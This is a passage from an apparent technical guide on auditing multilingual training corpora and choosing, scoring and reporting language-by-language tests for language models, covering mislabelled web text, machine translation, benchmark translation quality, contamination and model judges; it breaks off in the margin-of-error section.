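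Language labels can greatly overstate how much usable text a corpus has in Lombard, a language with about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. For *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026), a native speaker labelled 100 random items from each of several collections. HPLT 3.0, a large web corpus, has 1.6 million items labelled Lombard, but only 12 percent of its sample was usable Lombard. Another 87 percent was wrong, including many texts in neighbouring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. With a sample of 100, the true usable share could be from about 7 to 20 percent. Glot500, a smaller corpus, has 342,000 Lombard items, and 45 percent of its sample was usable. On these estimates, HPLT contains about 190,000 usable items and Glot500 about 150,000, although HPLT has nearly five times as many items labelled Lombard.

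### Checking a sample with speakers

Researchers have known for several years that small samples expose such failures. For *Quality at a Glance*, 51 volunteers labelled about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language sections of five web collections. They marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all, and also marked wrong translations in collections of translated text. At least 15 of the 205 sections had no usable text. Averages could hide these failures. In one collection, mC4, 72 percent of the lines were correct when every language counted equally, but 93 percent were correct when languages were weighted by size. An English speaker could label 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes, but the hardest cases, in languages the volunteer did not know, took up to two hours.

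Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023), in *MADLAD-400*, made this kind of review part of building a corpus. Two of them reviewed 20 documents in each of 498 languages, most of which they did not speak, and searched the web for clues. They discarded 79 languages, moved five collections that were in the wrong language, and wrote new filters for the rest. Cleaning cut the corpus from 5 trillion tokens to 2.8 trillion. The median per language fell much more sharply, from 7.1 million tokens to 1.2 million, so a count taken before cleaning would most exaggerate the amount of text in small languages.

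People who don't know a language can catch only obvious errors. They would recognise the Romanian car advertisements that Signoroni and Rychlý found in Glot500's Lombard data, but they could not tell Eastern Lombard from Western. Nearly all the usable text followed Western spelling. CulturaX appeared to be 98 percent Eastern, but 93 percent of its sample was boilerplate, mostly program-written Wikipedia pages about towns and stations. Even a native speaker could not always assign a text to one spelling system.

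It also helps to mix random pages into the sample without telling the speaker which are which. Šuppa and colleagues used an AI agent to look for systematic defects in the 26.5 million Slovak documents of FineWeb2. It identified seven suspicious groups, and a native speaker labelled pages from those groups together with random ones. In six of the groups, between 53 and 100 percent of the pages were in the wrong language, in mixed languages or useless, compared with 8 percent of the random pages. One of the six consisted of Czech pages labelled as Slovak. Each run of the agent cost less than $3. The team also tried simple rules for choosing 300 pages to give the same AI model. The best rule led to more confirmed defects than any single run of the agent, at less than half the cost.

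Checking labelled pages shows how many labels are wrong, but not how many pages in the language the software missed. To estimate that, the developer can ask speakers to collect pages independently, for instance from local forums and newspapers, and measure what share the software recognises.

### Machine-translated and generated text

A machine-translated page passes a language check because it is in the right language. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) detected such text in bulk by taking 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, from web pages collected between 2017 and 2020, and grouping those that were translations of one another. Translations of sentences that existed in eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic quality measure than those of sentences that existed in only two. The team concluded that machines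 had produced most of the sentences that existed in eight or more languages.

These widely translated sentences were especially common in lower-resource languages. In the ten languages with the least data, a translated sentence existed in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5 percent of English sentences with one translation and 40.1 percent of those in eight or more languages. The researchers looked up a sample of the sentences in eight or more languages and found that most came from low-quality English articles, on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work. They suspect that site owners translated such articles in bulk to earn advertising money.

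A developer can therefore flag a sentence that exists in many languages as probably machine-translated. This method would also flag the Bible, so it is best to set aside known scripture first. It would miss pages machine-translated into only one language. The original study also does not cover languages that translation software did not support, or text written by chatbots since 2020.

Machine-generated text can spread quickly. The largest defect the Slovak audit found was a group of 1.4 million generated documents on free web-hosting services. These documents were almost absent before 2022 but made up 38.7 percent of the Slovak pages in one crawl from 2023. FineWeb2's filters had let them through, and most would have passed stricter filters.

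Machine translation is harder to confirm. The agent also suspected that a group of Slovak sites was machine-translated, but the native speaker found a defect in only 1 of 14 pages. The pages could still be machine-translated, because the speaker was judging language and usefulness, and a fluent machine translation can pass on both. The developer should record the share of machine-translated text separately from the error rate. Keeping such text can be reasonable in a language that has little else, provided the developer publishes that share.

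### Classifying genre and source

The web address is the easiest clue to a page's source, and the agent used it to find the Slovak content farm. Genre is harder to identify. The catalogue gave a genre for only 9.9 percent of the Harvard volumes. Cargnelutti and colleagues instead trained a classifier to assign each volume one of 20 subjects, using details such as title, author, date and language. Its labels matched the existing classification for 97.8 percent of 1,000 volumes held back for testing, but librarians have not reviewed its labels for the rest of the collection. Subject also differs from genre, since a statute, a student textbook and a pamphlet against lawyers could all belong under law. To find out how much chat or how many official forms the corpus contains, a developer has to train a classifier on those categories and have speakers check it in each language.

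One genre dominates the data in many languages. Kudugunta and colleagues found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of the 498 languages they reviewed, and of Jehovah's Witnesses material in 37. Language identification can add to this imbalance because, for many rare languages, identifiers are trained mainly on religious text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence that GlotLID is biased toward such text when it sorts web pages. Chat in these languages may therefore exist online but not reach the corpus. Lowering the identifier's threshold and having speakers read the extra pages would show whether this has happened.

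### Choosing the unit

A language's share of a corpus can vary widely depending on what the developer counts. In *TokEval*, a study of tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), Meister (2026) trained small models on a mixture of English, mathematics, program code and FineWeb2 text in 30 other languages.

| What the share measures | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes of the 30 languages in FineWeb2 | 32.9% | 11.8% |
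| Documents of the 30 languages in the mixture | 33.7% | 6.1% |
| Bytes of the 30 languages in the mixture | 54.2% | 3.9% |
| Bytes of the whole mixture | 18.1% | 1.3% |

Meister's program drew one document at a time, choosing its language with a probability that depended on the language's estimated number of characters in FineWeb2. About a third of the documents were Russian, close to Russian's share of the source. But the Russian documents averaged about 8,500 bytes and the others about 3,700, so Russian made up more than half of the bytes. If a developer published only the source shares, readers would seriously underestimate how much Russian these models were trained on and overestimate how much Chinese.

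When some kinds of document are longer than others, document counts don't show how much of the text each kind makes up. The Slovak content farm was 5.3 percent of the documents but 12.3 percent of the words. When Kudugunta and colleagues filtered pornography out of their Chinese data, they removed 17 percent of the documents and 56 percent of the file size.

Byte counts reflect the length of a text, but they also depend on its script. In the usual encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and most Chinese characters three. Tokens are closer to what the model processes, but their number depends on the tokenizer. Across five tokenizers, the count for the Harvard books ranged from 248 billion to 311 billion tokens. A tokenizer poorly suited to a language splits its words into more pieces, which makes the language appear to have more data. The developer should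 therefore report the token count, name the tokenizer, and add a count in characters or bytes.

Repetition also complicates the count, because developers often train a model on the same text several times to make up for a shortage. Kudugunta and colleagues allowed up to ten passes through the data for any language when training their translation models. One million tokens used ten times add up to 10 million training tokens, but only 1 million of them are unique. Both figures are useful if the developer says which is which.

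Developers should count the data used in later training separately because there is so much less of it than pretraining data. Suppose Hindi makes up 1 percent of a pretraining corpus of 10 trillion tokens, and the developer then trains the model on 100,000 sample conversations, none of them in Hindi. A combined figure would still be about 1 percent and would not show that the model was never trained on an assistant's answer in Hindi. For this stage, the developer should count conversations as well as tokens, note how many conversations are translations from English, and count separately the examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

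### How well data predicts ability

Many people infer a model's ability in a language directly from the amount of data in that language. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) notes that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, and argues that models will be less useful in languages that lack data. This is true on average. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages, with the languages grouped by the resource classes of Joshi and colleagues. The mean score rose with each class, from 0.42 in class 1 to 0.70 in class 5. The classes are only a rough substitute for each language's share of the training data, which the team did not measure.

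The amount of text on the web is a weaker guide to how well a particular language or model will score. On tests of knowledge and understanding, class 4 languages averaged 0.542, barely above the 0.536 of class 3. Differences between models accounted for two thirds of the variation in those scores, so two models can perform very differently in the same language.

The best predictor of a model's performance in a language was how similar its internal representations of that language and English were. Uppadhyay and colleagues gave each model the same sentences in both languages and compared the patterns of numbers the sentences produced inside the model. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity went with 6.5 more points on understanding and 9.4 more on reasoning. This would be expected from cross-lingual transfer, but more training data may itself make the representations more similar,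 so the result does not show that data matters little. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train models that differ only in the amount of training text in one language.

Models can also acquire abilities one would not expect from a count of their training data. Kudugunta and colleagues trained one model only on ordinary text in many languages, with no paired translations. When they prompted it to translate into English from languages such as Czech, Hindi and Turkish, it scored 2.3 BLEU. With one example translation in the prompt, it scored 25.1. Their largest dedicated translation model, trained on billions of paired sentences, scored 34.6.

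Cross-lingual transfer may explain much of that ability, but so may stray foreign text, including web pages that happen to give the same sentence in two languages. If 0.1 percent of a 10-trillion-token "English" corpus were in other languages, that would be 10 billion tokens, more than 8,000 times as many as the median language has in the cleaned MADLAD-400. Researchers therefore can't safely attribute an ability to transfer until someone has searched the corpus for text in the language.

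More text doesn't guarantee more ability, either. In the Québec French and Kiriol experiments, the kind of text affected the scores, so token counts for a language mean little without genres and error rates.

Few developers report in detail how much of their training text is in each language and genre. These figures can support a claim that the training data included text in a language. They can also help a developer decide what to test first, since a genre with almost no text is a likely weak point. They cannot show whether the model does a task well or badly in the language. That requires testing the model with questions that were not in the training data.

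### A sample coverage table

The developer who wanted to say "supports Arabic" could publish the following table for pretraining, in which all the numbers are invented. The developer counted tokens with its own tokenizer, after removing duplicates and before repeating any text. For each row with a count, speakers of the variety checked 300 random pages, so the measured error rate is within about 6 percentage points of the true rate. An error is a page that is in another language or variety or contains no usable text.

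| Language | Variety | Script | Tokens | Main genres | Machine-translated | Checked error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Standard | Arabic | 50 billion | News 40%, religion 20%, official pages 3% | 15% | 4% |
| Arabic | Egyptian | Arabic | 2 billion | Social media 55%, encyclopaedia 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Arabic | Egyptian | Latin | 30 million | Comments and chat 95% | 1% | 40% |
| Arabic | Levantine | Arabic | 600 million | Social media 80% | 2% | 30% |
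| Arabic | Levantine | Latin | Not counted | Not known | Not known | Not checked |
| Arabic | Moroccan | Arabic | 200 million | Social media 75% | 2% | 45% |
| Arabic | Moroccan | Latin | 10 million | Comments and chat 95% | Not known | 60% |

The clinic in Casablanca could estimate that the corpus contains about 4 million tokens of genuine Moroccan Arabic in Latin letters, assuming the pages wrongly identified as Moroccan Arabic are about as long as the correct ones. Almost all of it is comments and chat, so the model has had little chance to learn how Moroccans describe symptoms to a doctor. "Not counted" for Levantine in Latin letters means nobody looked, so the amount is unknown.

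A second table would cover later training. Suppose it listed 40,000 conversations in Standard Arabic, 90 percent of them machine-translated from English, along with 1,000 in Egyptian and none in Levantine or Moroccan. The clinic would then know that any skill the model has at replying in Moroccan Arabic comes from pretraining or transfer, and that nobody has trained it on examples of refusing dangerous requests in that variety.

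## Choosing tests for each language

A developer choosing a test for a language has to decide where the questions will come from, check whether the model may have seen them in training, and decide how to score the answers.

### Translated, adapted and natively authored tests

There are three ways to get test questions in a language.

| Kind of test | How people make it | Main advantage | Main drawback |
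|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | Translators or software translate an existing test, usually from English | Low cost, and the same questions in every language | Unnatural wording, mistakes and foreign content |
| Adapted | Translators also replace foreign names, places and examples | More familiar content, with most questions still matching | Replacements can spoil a question |
| Natively authored | Speakers write or collect questions in the language | Natural wording and local content | High cost, and scores that are hard to compare between languages |

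The best argument for translating a test is that its scores can be compared across languages. If a model scores 80 percent on a test in Spanish and 60 percent on the same test in Yoruba, and both translations are good, the difference is probably due to the language. If separate teams wrote the two tests, the Yoruba questions may be harder, or the genre may differ. Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, point to a well-known collection of grammatically labelled text. Its main English part covers nine kinds of writing, while its Yoruba and Wolof parts contain only the Bible.

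Translating a test can raise or lower a model's score. Translation mistakes make questions harder, but translated text also tends to keep the phrasing of the original (translationese). Such text may be easier for a model trained mostly on English than what speakers of the language write. Translated tests also leave out whatever the English original lacked. Choenni and colleagues cite a study in which a model understood "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree" but failed on the equivalent Indonesian saying, which is about bamboo shoots and their clump.

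English questions also can't test grammar that English lacks. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) uses correct and incorrect sentences written by linguists in 30 languages. Each depends on a feature absent from English, such as the Finnish rule that the vowels of a suffix must match those of the word. The best of 53 models scored only 0.36, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the models' mistakes were mostly accepting incorrect sentences. The linguists kept the items that were hardest for current models, so the score understates how well models handle ordinary grammar. Still, the results show that a model can translate competently into a language and miss errors that a native speaker would notice.

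### What the existing tests cover

A developer looking for ready-made tests will mostly find translations. Uppadhyay and colleagues audited 51 benchmarks, containing 242 datasets in 219 languages, and counted every pairing of a dataset with a language. Of these pairs, 56 percent were translations from English, 36 percent were natively authored and 8 percent were partly adapted. When each dataset is counted only once, 53 percent were originally authored and 35 percent were translated. The shares differ because translated datasets usually cover many more languages than natively authored ones.

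Languages with the least data have the fewest natively authored tests. About 20 percent of the pairs for class 0 languages are natively authored, compared with about 40 percent for class 5. More than half of the tests for class 0 languages concern translation or sorting texts into categories, while the best-resourced languages have tests for many more kinds of task.

Many languages depend on a single dataset, but the audit gives inconsistent figures for how many. It repeatedly reports 36 percent, which would be about 79 of the 219 languages, but also reports 48 languages, which is 22 percent. By either figure, one bad dataset could mislead people about what models can do in dozens of languages.

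### Foreign content in translated tests

Developers often report scores on translations of MMLU, an English test from 2020 with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For example, Gemma 4's published score is on MMMLU, a professional translation into 14 languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of the original test depends on knowledge of a particular place or culture.

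Global MMLU took 50 random questions from each subject in the MMLU test, 2,850 in all, and had 200 annotators judge whether answering each one correctly required cultural knowledge, geographic knowledge or knowledge of a dialect. The paper calls a question culturally sensitive if it required any of these, and culturally agnostic otherwise. A question about who votes in the United States is sensitive, and so is one about the costs of a "Mom & Pop" business, an American expression for a small family firm. The sampled questions on computer security were all agnostic.

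The sensitive questions made up 28 percent of the sample. They included 68 percent of the humanities questions but only 30 of the 950 in science, technology and mathematics. Most concerned the West, with 64.5 percent of the region labels for North America and 20.4 percent for Europe. A high score on the sensitive questions in Vietnamese is therefore mainly evidence that the model can discuss American and European matters in Vietnamese.

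Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language on the whole sample and on each part. They report that models moved an average of 3.7 positions from their whole-sample ranking on the agnostic questions and 7.3 on the sensitive ones. These figures appear to be totals for all 14 models, because no model moves more than three places in the published results for 16 languages. If so, the average model moved about a quarter of a place on the agnostic questions and half a place on the sensitive ones. The ranking changed most in Chinese, where twelve models moved a total of 16 places on the sensitive questions. Some models moved more consistently, such as Qwen 2.5 7B, which fell three places in Chinese, French, German, Hindi and Spanish.

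The difference may have causes other than culture. The agnostic questions make up 72 percent of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall one. The sensitive questions come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, so a model that is good at history would rank higher on them regardless of culture. Still, reporting the two scores separately, as Singh and colleagues recommend, takes no extra effort and shows how much of a result depends on foreign knowledge. But Global MMLU adds no local questions, and separate scores do not make up for their absence.

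### When a translation is good enough

The quality of translated tests varies greatly even within one language. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, checked 12 tests used for Icelandic. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, labelled up to 250 random items from each test as valid, flawed or severely flawed.

| Test | How it was made | Result |
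|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | People translated and adapted it | No severely flawed items |
| ARC (school science), version 1 | Machine translation, with names adapted | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| ARC (school science), version 2 | Machine translation | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Machine translation | Under 10% valid |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | Machine translation | No valid items |

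The MMLU sample had only 28 items, and the three raters often disagreed about how bad an item was. But none of them found any valid items among the 250 from HellaSwag. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated both versions of ARC, so knowing which translation system a developer used is not enough to predict a test's quality.

Automatically adapting names caused new mistakes. In one ARC question, the chemist Louis Pasteur became "Louis Guðmundsson", which removed the clue that the question depended on. Human translations can also contain errors. According to the Belebele paper, the benchmark's translators did not use machine translation, yet in an Icelandic question about places, the correct answer, the country Turkey, is translated as the word for the bird. Tests built from original Icelandic text can be flawed too. One grammar test drew on parliamentary records and included sentences interrupted by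 the note "Speaker rings" as examples of correct Icelandic.

Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure how these flaws affect scores. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) machine-translated four tests into 198 languages. Where professional translations also existed, they ran the same models on both versions and compared the scores. The models were older, and every question asked for a choice among a few fixed answers, such as which of two endings fits a story.

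Most scores were close on the two versions. The paper gives the average difference as under 1.5 points in one place and about 2.6 percent in another. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model Aya-101's scores on the two versions were within one point of each other in all 14 languages. On the test of story endings, it scored 94 percent on both versions in Spanish, but machine translation lowered its score from 83 to 75 percent in Basque and from 94 to 86 percent in Burmese. The languages ranked in much the same order on both versions, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.99 (1 would mean an identical order).

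To improve the tests, the team used another AI model to find serious translation errors, then dropped items with more than two. In Aya-101's results on story endings, this closed the gap in Arabic but more than doubled it in Basque. Automatic filtering therefore can't replace having speakers check a sample.

These results are compatible with the Icelandic ones. A model can often choose the right ending for a short story despite clumsy wording, so a test full of unnatural sentences may still give about the same score. Translation errors matter more in science questions because a wrong technical term can make a question unanswerable. Rajaee and colleagues also compared machine translation only with human translation. Both versions had the same foreign content, so the study can't show that either would match a test originally written in the language.

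*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared seven pairs of native and translated tests. How well the translated test could replace the native one depended on how much the two overlapped in content and in the local knowledge they required. Translated tests are therefore reasonable for comparing many languages on short, everyday questions with fixed answers, provided the translation software handles those languages well. They are poorly suited to testing knowledge of local institutions, specialist vocabulary or natural style.

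Testing many languages is useful because the languages that already have tests may not be typical. On a two-choice test of cause and effect, the model BLOOMz averaged 63.0 percent in the original test's low-resource languages, but 54.3 percent, little better than guessing, across all the low-resource languages that Rajaee and colleagues added. Aya-101 did not show the same drop on every test, so the size of the bias from relying on already-tested languages depends on the model.

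For languages with no tests, *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) suggests measuring how well a model translates and using the result to decide where to test further. The proposal is based on a comparison of 14 models across nine benchmarks. *PluraMath* (2026) notes that translation quality predicts results less well on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, such as mathematics. It also describes a compromise that several recent benchmarks use, in which software translates the questions and native speakers correct them. Correcting the language doesn't make the content local, so even a flawless Icelandic translation of ARC can include a question about why Nevada gets so little rain.

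Before relying on any translated test, a developer can repeat the Icelandic check by having two or three speakers label 100 random items. The speakers should mark wrong answers, unnatural language and foreign content separately, because each needs a different fix.

### Contamination across languages

Contamination means that test questions, or translations of them, were in the training data. A model may then remember answers instead of working them out. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on an English test also got inflated scores on its translations. Translated tests are especially vulnerable because their English originals have often been online for years.

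Outsiders rarely have access to the training data, so they look for indirect signs. Uppadhyay and colleagues applied two methods to seven fairly small open models.

In the first, called STAMP, an AI model writes nine paraphrases of every question. If the tested model does reliably better on the original wording than on the paraphrases, it has probably seen the original. The team flagged each combination of model and language where the gap was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

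| Test | Released | Model-language pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (recognising paraphrases) | 2019 | 67.9% |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2022 | 45.5% |
| AfriMGSM (mathematics, African languages) | 2024 | 21.0% |
| Global MMLU (exam questions) | 2024 | 1.7% |
| INCLUDE (knowledge) | 2024 | 1.0% |
| MILU (knowledge, Indian languages) | 2024 | 0.0% |

At that level, about 5 percent of uncontaminated pairs should be flagged by chance, so the results for the last three tests give no sign of contamination. But they don't show that the tests will stay clean, because four of the seven models came out before INCLUDE and MILU or about a month after, and had little opportunity to train on them. Global MMLU also has an English original from 2020. A model that had learned its answers might do equally well on a translated question and its paraphrases, and STAMP would then find no gap.

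The second method is a quiz in which the model has to pick the original question from among copies that another AI model has altered by replacing some words with synonyms. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The average score was 32.6 percent for PAWS-X and 30.9 percent for MGSM, while averages for the other tests ranged from 14.7 to 21.7 percent.

Both methods work unevenly across languages because they depend on an AI model to write the paraphrases or altered copies. In the Amharic part of AfriMGSM, the copies differed from the originals by only 5.8 percent, which made the original almost impossible to pick out. The models recognised 45.7 percent of AfriMGSM's English questions but only 15.3 percent of those in other languages. That could mean less contamination in the African languages, or only that the quiz doesn't work in them. Changing the test's name on the same 100 English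 questions also changed one model's recognition rate by 23 points.

Detection methods can also give conflicting results. Earlier studies, which mostly looked for overlapping or memorised text, found signs of contamination on the translation test FLORES in all seven models they examined, but STAMP flagged only 1.2 percent of pairs. A positive result from one method is therefore a reason to distrust a score, but a negative result in a low-resource language is only weak evidence that there is no contamination. Uppadhyay and colleagues advise checking that a detector works in each language and using more than one detector.

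Prevention is more dependable. The developer can commission new questions after the model's training data has been collected and keep them off the web. Burkert and colleagues keep their questions private and publish only examples and scores. But outsiders cannot look for mistakes in a private test, as Ingimundarson and colleagues did with the Icelandic tests. To allow such checks, the developer can let a few independent speakers inspect the questions under an agreement not to publish them, or release the old questions whenever new ones replace them.

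### Choosing a scoring method

The scoring method can affect a test's result as much as the questions do. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested models on pairs of sentences in 101 languages, with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence in each pair. They measured which sentence a model gave a higher probability, either with no introduction or after a short one in English or the language being tested. They also asked the model which sentence was correct. Six models without assistant training averaged 84.0 percent accuracy with the introduction in the tested language and 70.1 percent with the question. One Llama model scored 83.2 percent with that introduction and 54.5 percent with the question, where guessing would give 50 percent.

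Reporting only the higher figure would overstate what users can expect, because they read a chatbot's answers and never see its probabilities. A claim about a chatbot should therefore be based on the text it writes, even though the lower figure may understate what the model knows about the language. The tests should use the same type of prompt in every language, and the developer should report which language the instructions were in.

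The best way to score written answers depends on what kind of answer the task calls for.

| Answer | Scoring method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A choice from a list, or a number | Exact match with the right answer | Rejecting the right number because it is in local digits |
| A name or short phrase | Exact match with a list of accepted forms | Rejecting other spellings and word endings |
| A translation or summary | Overlap with a reference text, and speakers' ratings of a sample | Penalising good paraphrases |
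| Advice, explanation or conversation | Speakers' ratings, or a model as judge after a check against speakers | Rewarding fluent but wrong answers |

Exact match is easy to run and transparent, but it rejects more correct answers in some languages than in others. If the answer key has "Ankara" and a model answers in Turkish with "Ankara'da" (in Ankara), the answer is right, but exact match will mark it wrong because the letters differ. English has fewer such endings, so exact match would underestimate the model's accuracy more in Turkish than in English. Having speakers of the language read a sample of the answers marked wrong will show how often this happens.

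Reference metrics compare a text with one or more human versions. BLEU, used in several of the studies described earlier, counts matching words and word sequences. chrF counts matching sequences of letters, so a word with a different ending still gets partial credit. Both give a good answer a low score if it uses different words from the reference. They remain useful for translation, and *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends keeping chrF alongside other methods because it can reveal text in the wrong variety of a language. For example, a fluent Standard Arabic reply to a request for Moroccan Arabic would share fewer words with a Moroccan reference.

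Speakers of the variety are the best judges of open answers, although they are slow and expensive and can disagree. They may also misjudge a dialect they don't know well, so a Cairo speaker is the wrong person to rate Sa'idi. The developer should record which varieties the raters speak and what they know about the subject. Only 8 of the 51 benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues audited describe the people who labelled the data.

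### Using a model as judge

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers. This is fast and often works well in English, but model graders tend to be less reliable in languages with less data. Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, had ten models grade the same 500 items in each of seven languages and measured how well their grades correlated with human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

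| Judge | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The correlation with human scores dropped from English to Telugu by 0.05 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 0.22 for the larger Llama model, so a judge's English results don't predict how much worse it will do in other languages. Each item had the same human score in every language, so a bad Telugu version of an answer could also have lowered the correlation. Surprisingly, most of the judges did worse when the prompt included a reference answer. All ten models are now old, so the pattern is more informative than the exact numbers.

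Other studies measure whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages. They use Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, with a kappa of 0.54 on a task with yes-or-no verdicts and 0.32 on a task with grades. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) tested one judge on six datasets and found the highest kappa, 0.55, on a dataset where only 56 percent of the judge's verdicts were right. On another dataset, its kappa was 0.24 but 74 percent of its verdicts were right.

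Researchers often don't check model judges against people in the languages where that check matters most. *Challenges and Recommendations* reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or with known answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a judge for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. The review also cites a study in which GPT-4 gave higher scores than people did when human raters disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. A judge with that bias would hide the weaknesses a developer is trying to find.

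A numerical example shows how this can happen. Suppose speakers read 100 of a chatbot's answers in Egyptian Arabic typed in Latin letters.

| | Speakers accept | Speakers reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 74 | 13 | 87 |
| Judge rejects | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the speakers on 85 of the 100 answers. However, both accept most answers, so they would agree on about 69 even if the judge accepted the same number at random. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the judge achieves: (85 − 69) / (100 − 69), or about 0.5. More importantly, the judge accepts 13 of the 24 bad answers and scores the model at 87 percent instead of 76. With a pass mark of 80, the developer would wrongly list this cell as supported.

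The developer should check the judge separately in every language, variety and script, measuring how many bad answers it catches as well as its overall agreement. Models tend to prefer their own output, so using a judge from a different company than the tested model reduces the risk of favouritism. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) notes that judges can change their verdict when the order of two answers is reversed, so the judge should see each pair in both orders.

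Translation can be tested without a judge that knows the language. Burkert and colleagues have the tested model translate an English text into the language and back, and three judges from different companies compare the two English versions. They checked the judges against professional annotators. The English versions can match even if the translation between them is poor, for example because it follows the English word for word, so speakers of the language still need to read some of the translations. The method does not help with testing advice or conversation.

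### Tests for the Arabic chatbot

The developer from the earlier example has eight cells to test, all on answering questions about a text. It could choose the following tests.

| Cells | Source of the questions | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic news | An existing translated reading test, plus new questions on recent local articles | Exact match |
| Egyptian, Levantine and Moroccan chat in Arabic letters | New questions by speakers in each country, plus 50 shared questions translated into all three varieties | Speakers for 100 answers per cell, and a judge for the rest if it agrees with them well enough |
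| Egyptian and Moroccan chat in Latin letters | New questions by people who normally type this way | Speakers only |
| Standard Arabic and Moroccan official forms | New questions based on real forms and applicants' entries | Exact match with a list of accepted answers |

The 50 shared questions allow a fair comparison between the three countries, and the locally written ones test how well the model handles questions that people there ask. The developer should report the two scores separately, because averaging them would mix a difference in language with a difference in content. If money runs short, the developer can spend less on the news test, where a translated test and automatic scoring are most likely to be adequate, and use the savings to hire speakers for the Moroccan cells.

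## Calculating and reporting results language by language

After testing, a developer has a score for every cell and often wants to publish a single number. The following invented example shows what readers can miss if they see only that number. Two models answer the same 400 four-option multiple-choice questions in each of five languages.

| Language | Model A | Model B | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
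| English | 88 | 76 | 40% |
| Spanish | 86 | 75 | 25% |
| Hindi | 79 | 74 | 25% |
| Swahili | 66 | 71 | 7% |
| Amharic | 45 | 68 | 3% |
| Simple average | 72.8 | 72.8 | |

Both models average 72.8 percent, and both score lowest in Amharic. Model A scores 45 percent in Amharic, 43 points below its best language, while model B scores 68 percent, 8 points below its best. An Amharic speaker who compared the averages would see a tie, although model B gets 92 more of the 400 Amharic questions right. Model A is better for an English speaker because it gets 48 more of the English questions right.

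### What each average measures

A simple average gives every language equal weight. A user-weighted average multiplies each score by the language's share of users and adds the results. For model A, this is 0.40 × 88 + 0.25 × 86 + 0.25 × 79 + 0.07 × 66 + 0.03 × 45 = 82.4. For model B, it is 74.7. The two models tie on the simple average, but model A has a clear lead on the user-weighted one.

The simple average estimates how well a model does in a language picked at random from the five. The weighted average estimates how often it correctly answers a user picked at random, if users each ask about the same number of questions and their questions resemble those in the test. A company choosing a model for its existing customers has good reason to use the weighted average. But that average is poor evidence that a model is multilingual, because languages with few users barely affect it. If model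 A's Amharic score fell from 45 to 25, the score expected from guessing, its weighted average would drop only from 82.4 to 81.8.

Weighting the average by each language's share of users also leaves out people who have given up on the product. Weighting by the number of speakers includes them, but it also counts people who may never use the product. The developer can publish whichever average it prefers, as long as it states the weights and gives the score for each language so that readers can apply their own weights.

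### Correcting for guessing

On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing scores about 25 percent. Model A's Amharic score is 0.51 of its English score (45 / 88), which makes it look about half as good in Amharic. The usual correction subtracts the guessing rate and rescales the rest:

corrected score = (score − guessing rate) / (100 − guessing rate)

This gives (45 − 25) / 75 = 27 percent for Amharic and (88 − 25) / 75 = 84 percent for English, so the ratio falls to 0.32. For model B, the ratio falls only from 0.89 to 0.84.

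The correction assumes that a model either can answer a question without guessing or picks at random among all four options. Real models can often rule out an option or two, and some choose a particular position in the list more often than others, so 27 percent is only a rough estimate of the share of questions model A can answer without guessing. The correction is still important when comparing tests with different numbers of options, because 45 percent is a weak score with four options and worse than guessing with two.

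### Margins of error

A test uses only a sample of the questions people could ask, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For a score p, written as a fraction, on n questions, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

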